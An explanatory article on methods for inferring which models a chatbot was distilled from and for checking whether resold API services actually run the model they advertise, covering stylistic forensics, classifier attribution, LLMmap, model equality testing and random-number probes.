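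For example, suppose models A and B both overuse "flickered" and "hummed", while C and D overuse neither. If A and B share a branch, each habit has to arise only once. If A shares a branch with C, and B with D, each habit has to arise or disappear twice, so the program would choose the first tree.

A tree suits chatbots less well than it suits most animals, because it gives each model only one line of descent, and a chatbot can learn from two rival models, a public dataset and its own predecessor at the same time. The method also places every model somewhere on the tree, even if none of its real ancestors are in the comparison. And because similarity is symmetric, the method can't show which of two similar models learned from the other. An investigator needs other evidence for that, such as release dates.

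Many of the entries are also too common to help much. "Flickered" appeared in 98.5 per cent of the profiles and "voice barely whisper" in 68.7 per cent. Paech and colleagues caution that the profiles depend on the kind of writing, so a tree based on business reports might look different from one based on stories.

They also trained a version of Gemma 3 12B to avoid its overused words and phrases, which removed about 90 per cent of them with almost no loss of writing quality. In the resulting tree, this version was closer to human authors than any other model was, although it came directly from Gemma. A developer could probably hide a teacher's influence in a similar way.

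### DeepSeek, OpenAI and Gemini

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It released an update, R1-0528, in May. In Paech's tree, DeepSeek's model had moved from OpenAI's models to Google's. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) reports Paech's conclusion that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini to generate training data.

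Some users had a similar impression. In thezvi's *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, a collection of reactions to the update, one user detects a distinct Gemini flavour and another argues that the change in style makes distillation likely. A third points out that Gemini's reasoning had been openly visible, which would have made it easy to copy. But one user thinks many of the outputs "smell like 4o", an OpenAI model.

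According to thezvi, DeepSeek had explicitly denied using distillation for the original R1. In the supplementary material to its paper on the model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the claim about Gemini.

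Chatbot answers on the web could explain some of the original R1's resemblance to OpenAI's models. They don't explain the change in May well, because DeepSeek built R1-0528 on the same base model, which it had released in December 2024. The change must have come from post-training. That makes training on Gemini's answers more plausible, but DeepSeek could also have changed its reward model or used a dataset of Gemini's answers that somebody else had collected. We can't tell from a model's style whether a company queried Gemini itself or downloaded such a dataset, although only the first would clearly have broken Google's terms.

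Whether R1 was distilled from another model matters for more than the terms of service. thezvi argues that distillation wouldn't make R1 less capable, but that a company that depends on distillation is further from taking the lead than it appears from its models.

### Why the closest match may not be the teacher

Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, made a related claim about DeepSeek and OpenAI. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, its researchers Yehonatan Bitton, Elad Bitton and Shai Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers to recognise text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models, and counted a match only if all three agreed. By this standard, 74.2 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's texts matched OpenAI.

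Copyleaks had a commercial interest in a striking result, but its rule was stricter than a forced choice because it allowed a text to match none of the models. The 74.2 per cent figure lacks a good comparison. To judge how strongly it supports distillation, a reader would need to know how often text from a model never trained on OpenAI's answers would match OpenAI's models.

The left-out-model test by Sun and colleagues suggests that a classifier could often match a model to one it was not trained on. When Grok was left out, their classifiers labelled 82.8 per cent of its answers as ChatGPT's, and they did the same with most of Claude's and Gemini's answers when each of those was left out. If a close match proved descent, all three models would have been trained on ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT may also just have written in the most typical chatbot style of the time, so that classifiers tended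 to choose it when the correct model was not an option.

When ChatGPT was the model left out, the classifier attributed 55.9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT in the test, came out about seven months before Phi-4, so it can't have been trained on Phi-4's output. The influence probably ran the other way, since Phi-4 was trained on a large amount of synthetic text and Microsoft has described GPT-4 as its teacher.

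DeepSeek-V3's answers were also mostly attributed to Phi-4 (76.0 per cent) when Phi-4 was an option. Copyleaks tested R1, not V3, but its classifiers did not have Phi-4 as an option, so their result could also have depended on which models were on the list.

A failure to match doesn't rule out distillation either. The three Copyleaks classifiers disagreed on 99.3 per cent of Phi-4's texts, so by that test Phi-4 resembled none of the four families, including OpenAI's.

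Shared training data can make two models alike even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after Sun and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Breunig expects similar convergence when developers share datasets or generate new ones with the same models. The name "Elara", for instance, was once distinctive but has spread to fantasy stories by many models.

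Similar raters or reward models could give two models the same tics without any shared training text. This is a good explanation for broad habits of length and layout, but not for a shared name like "Elara", because separate groups of raters have no obvious reason to favor the same unusual name. A shared arbitrary detail is therefore better evidence of shared text than frequent use of lists in both models, although the text may have come from a third model.

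Models from different companies also resemble each other in the subjects they write about. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history and collected about 300 lists. Two ChatGPT lists shared an average of 18 events per hundred, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. Most of the overlap between two ChatGPT lists is therefore not evidence of a common source. Kayser-Bril also cites research from Emily Wenger's laboratory at Duke University, which found that models become more similar as their training data overlap more.

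### Which families recent models resemble

Ko and colleagues applied their method to twelve recent models whose teachers, if any, have not been publicly established. The table shows the attribution percentages for eight of them.

| Model | Developer | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 31.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 |
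| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | MiniMax | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Grok-4.7 | xAI | 92.2 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

The other four, all from South Korean developers, were closest to GPT, with 59 to 73 per cent of their texts matched to it. Several results in the table are as lopsided as those for the students with stated teachers, but Ko and colleagues call them resemblances and don't conclude that these models were distilled.

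They are right to be cautious, because GPT was the closest family for eight of the twelve models. If none of the twelve had trained on GPT's answers, this would mean that two thirds of models not trained on them still come out closest to GPT. A GPT match would then be only 1.5 times as probable for a model trained on GPT's answers as for one that wasn't, even if the method correctly matched every model that was. If most of the eight did train on GPT's answers, a match is much stronger evidence, but the attribution figures can't show which assumption is right.

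Ko and colleagues also measured the share of texts that no imitator predicted better than the original model did before imitation training. This share was 68.2 per cent for Falcon3-7B and 74.6 per cent for Granite-3.0-8B, two models with no reported distillation from the three families. It ranged from 0.6 to 30.2 per cent for the six known students and never exceeded 1.5 per cent for the twelve recent models.

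On this measure, models without an established teacher look more like GPT, Claude or Gemini than most of the known students do. The measure may partly reflect how much a model writes like a large modern chatbot. Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B are small and date from 2024, so they aren't ideal for comparison. A large recent model shown not to have been trained on answers from any of the three families would be better, but one may be hard to find because so much of the web contains chatbot text.

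The Claude results need care because the method also mistook many texts by later Gemini models for Claude's. The same bias could increase the share of texts attributed to Claude for other models from 2026. It probably doesn't account for all of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's 93.8 per cent, especially since several models from the same year were closest to GPT.

These results don't settle the earlier dispute about Gemini. Of the twelve, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest share of texts attributed to Gemini, but more of its texts were attributed to GPT. Hardly any of V4-Pro's texts were attributed to Gemini. A developer's apparent teacher can change quickly, as it did between MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and M3. R1-0528 was not in the test, so DeepSeek may have used Gemini's answers in 2025 and later stopped.

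### Anthropic's evidence from account records

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request details and other technical indicators. By its count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Ko and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse when discussing recent cases of companies reusing other models' outputs.

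Account records avoid the main weakness of stylistic evidence, since shared datasets or similar raters can make two models write alike but can't explain millions of requests to Claude. The records can show that a company collected Claude's answers, but not that it trained a particular model on them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to those companies because it hasn't published the records.

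The stylistic results fit the accusations fairly well. MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and Kimi-K2.6 both resembled Claude strongly, and their developers accounted for almost all the exchanges Anthropic counted. DeepSeek accounted for far fewer, and its V4-Pro was closest to GPT. Because style and account records can mislead for different reasons, their agreement is more persuasive than either alone. The exceptions are MiniMax-M3, which was slightly closer to GPT, and GLM-5.2, which resembled Claude about as much as Kimi did even though Anthropic's February statement didn't accuse its developer.

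Some uses of a teacher model may leave little stylistic trace in the student. Anthropic said that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, much as a reward model would. A student trained on those grades would learn from its own answers and might never process a sentence that Claude wrote, so it could keep most of its own characteristic phrases.

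## Checking which model a service is running

A customer who pays for one model may get answers from another. A company that resells access can save money by sending requests to a smaller model, or to a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely. The customer sees only the output and has to trust the company about which model produced it.

Reselling is common where developers don't offer their models directly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 academic papers that had used at least one of 17 unofficial services, which it calls shadow APIs. If a service swapped the model, a paper that used it may report results for a model its authors never tested.

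Customers can question a service as often as they like, so they can use its answers to identify the model or just to test whether the service behaves like a genuine copy.

### Identifying a model with eight questions

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt. The researchers collected about 50 candidate questions and used a search program to pick a set that worked well together. Useful questions included asking who created the model, asking whether climate change is real, and requesting something harmful. Refusals help because different models word them differently and a system prompt rarely changes them.

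LLMmap turns each of its eight questions, together with the model's answer, into a list of numbers. A small neural network combines the lists and picks one of 42 model versions. For each version, the researchers trained the network on 75 setups with varied system prompts and settings, then tested it on system prompts that were not in the training data. It identified the right version 95.3 per cent of the time with all eight questions, and about 90 per cent with only three. Its accuracy was lowest, about 85 per cent, for Llama 3 70B Instruct, which it sometimes confused with another company's fine-tuned version of Llama.

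A second version of the tool stores a numerical signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of training and added only its signature, accuracy averaged about 81 per cent.

Modified models are harder to trace. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could identify the original model behind each of 22 modified models. LLMmap ranked the right one first in five cases and among the top three in 11. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model and sells it under a new name could therefore easily evade this method.

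### Why a model's own name is weak evidence

Asking a service "What model are you?" often gets a wrong answer. Pasquini and colleagues found that SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3, Phi-3-mini as GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B as a DeepMind model. They think this usually happens because developers train models on other models' outputs, which may include statements such as "I am ChatGPT". The name a model gives can therefore be a clue to its training data, but it doesn't show which model the service is running.

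A model that correctly says what it is usually names only its family, which doesn't help a customer who suspects that a service has replaced a large Llama with a small one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models about their size and compression and got reliable answers less than 5 per cent of the time. When they gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt that said they were LLaMA, the models gave their real names much less often, although some still contradicted the prompt.

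A model's answer about its own identity can still be useful as one marker among others. Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, but the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly called themselves Phi, so the mistake helps tell the two sizes apart. Pasquini and colleagues found that asking "Who created you?" worked better than asking for the model's name, because system prompts affected the answer less.

### Guessing the source of code-named models

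Developers sometimes test a model in public under a code name, so users can guess its source and later learn whether they were right. In spring 2024, models with names such as "gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena. Many users guessed that they came from OpenAI, and some expected GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o that May, an employee confirmed that the company had tested a version of it under the second name.

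Many developers also guessed wrong in March 2026 about Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API. They thought it was DeepSeek's next release, but Xiaomi then announced that it was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and people tend to remember the guesses that turned out to be right. An unreleased model is also hard to identify, because nobody outside the company has a genuine copy to compare it with. At best, its answers can show which existing models it resembles, and models from different developers can resemble each other for many reasons.

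### Comparing a service with a genuine copy

A customer who knows which model they ordered only needs to check whether the service's answers differ from the genuine model's by more than chance. They don't need to identify the model behind the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for such differences in *Model Equality Testing*.

In their main experiments, they took 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles and had each model continue them, with about ten continuations per fragment. They lined up pairs of continuations of the same fragment and counted the positions at which both had the same token. The test then calculates

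distance = average matches within the genuine sample + average matches within the service's sample − 2 × average matches between the samples

Suppose two continuations from the genuine model match at 12 positions on average, and two from the service also match at 12, but one from each match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly compared two samples from the genuine model.

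With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical signal in the text). It did much worse on the mildest compression. In comparisons among 13 models, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75 per cent of trials.

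In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models. They compared each service with both the full-precision model and a slightly compressed version, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, far more than chance would explain at their 1 per cent threshold. Perplexity's versions failed every test, while those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together.

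A failed test doesn't show that a company used another model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its answers suggest that the cause may be a setting that makes the model choose its words less randomly. In an example from Gao and colleagues, Perplexity's three continuations of a reference to a book all name St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year, while the original model gave more varied details.

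### What an audit of resold models found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used both methods on three shadow APIs, each offering the same eight models. LLMmap matched the official service to the right model in all eight cases. It matched 11 of the 24 resold versions to a different model from the one advertised.

The researchers tested the methods on six services they had set up themselves, three genuine and three running a substitute model. LLMmap was right in 96 per cent of trials and wrongly flagged a genuine service in 3 per cent. Equality testing was right in 88.3 per cent but missed nearly a fifth of the substitutions. At a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, fewer than one of the 24 resold versions should have failed by mistake, so most of the 11 that failed probably differed from the official service in some way.

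The names that LLMmap gave are less convincing. It matched "GPT-5" from two of the sellers to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the sellers' versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A small model could hardly have come that close, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.3 per cent on the same test. LLMmap may have just picked the nearest signature it had. In two other cases it matched a "mini" model to the larger, more expensive model from the same family, which a seller would have little reason to substitute.

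Even when the match is correct, a service may perform much worse than the official version. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three sellers, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was only about 37 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the official version. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the sellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply limited to save money.

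### Compressed models and partial swaps

A dishonest provider could make a much smaller change by serving a compressed copy of the model it advertises. Cai and colleagues trained a classifier to tell four models from their compressed copies, using the same kind that Sun and colleagues had used on single texts. Its accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, no better than guessing. Compression also hardly changed scores on standard exams. Llama 3 70B got 78.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test, and one compressed version got 77.8.

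A provider can also use the substitute for only some requests. When a compressed version supplied 20 per cent of the answers, equality testing flagged the service about 5 per cent of the time, which is the test's false alarm rate. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, had more success with partial swaps between different models. Their method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings of digits. Models are bad at producing random numbers, and each has its own biases. IRIS first learns which answers are unusual for the genuine model. If such answers make up a share a of the genuine model's output, q of the substitute's and f of the service's, then

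estimated share of swapped requests = (f − a) / (q − a)

For example, suppose 2 per cent of the genuine model's answers are unusual, compared with 62 per cent of the substitute's and 20 per cent of the service's. The estimated share of the service's answers that come from the substitute is then (20 − 2) / (62 − 2), or 30 per cent.

The researchers tested IRIS by mixing answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 requests and 30 per cent of answers swapped, it detected the swap 85 per cent of the time on average and raised false alarms in 1.7 per cent of cases without a swap. The 85 per cent average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, mostly closely related models, that IRIS could not tell apart well enough.

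IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies that served the same open model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to differences in compression and in the software that runs the model. Two companies can therefore appear to serve different models even when both are honest about which model they run.

More access would give stronger evidence. Some providers return the probability of each token. Cai and colleagues found these probabilities more revealing than the text, although they also vary slightly with hardware and software. Special processors can certify which model they are running, but the provider has to agree to use them and the customer has to trust the chip maker. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, using them reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent.

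### Many short answers compared with one text

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use very short answers. They ask a service five multiple-choice questions, such as to pick a letter, number or colour, 50 times each. They compare how often each answer appears with 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted copy of the model.

Repeating a question gives stronger evidence than asking it once. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 60 per cent of its answers and a substitute does so in 35 per cent. The genuine model is only 1.7 times as likely as the substitute to pick 7 in a single answer. But if a service picks 7 in 18 of 50 answers, the substitute is about 340 times as likely as the genuine model to produce that result. It is reasonable to multiply the evidence from each answer because the answers come from separate requests, whereas two phrases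 in one essay do not.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They report the check's overall accuracy with four of these as the advertised model, and it was above 99.5 per cent each time. One check of 250 requests cost less than five US cents. In simulations where the substitute was one of 15 known candidates, ten answers per question were enough to identify it 99.9 per cent of the time.

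A single ordinary text can also identify a service when the candidates are few and very different. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) identified which of five services had written an answer 97.8 per cent of the time from its first 800 characters. One text is much weaker evidence for telling apart closely related models, such as the Llama models that Modarres and colleagues compared. If the result is uncertain, an auditor can ask the service more questions, which isn't possible for an investigator who has only one text.

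### When the setup changes but the model stays the same

Sending more requests doesn't reveal why a service differs from the genuine copy. Miao and colleagues tested 26 changes to the system prompts or settings of four models, leaving the models themselves the same, though not every change was available for every model. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of the checks. The other three models often failed under some of these minor changes. When told to answer in lower case or in a fixed data format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 per cent of the checks.

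Adding web search can have an equally large effect. Żatuchin's classifier, trained on answers collected without search, recognised none of 120 Grok answers collected with search turned on. The records for the earlier answers don't include the Grok version, so it may also have changed.

An ordinary update can look like a swap too, since a service running the latest GPT-5.2 Instant might not match samples collected before a style change. Testing the service and the official version on the same day avoids this problem. Same-day testing doesn't help if the reseller adds a hidden system prompt, because the customer can't give the official version the same prompt.
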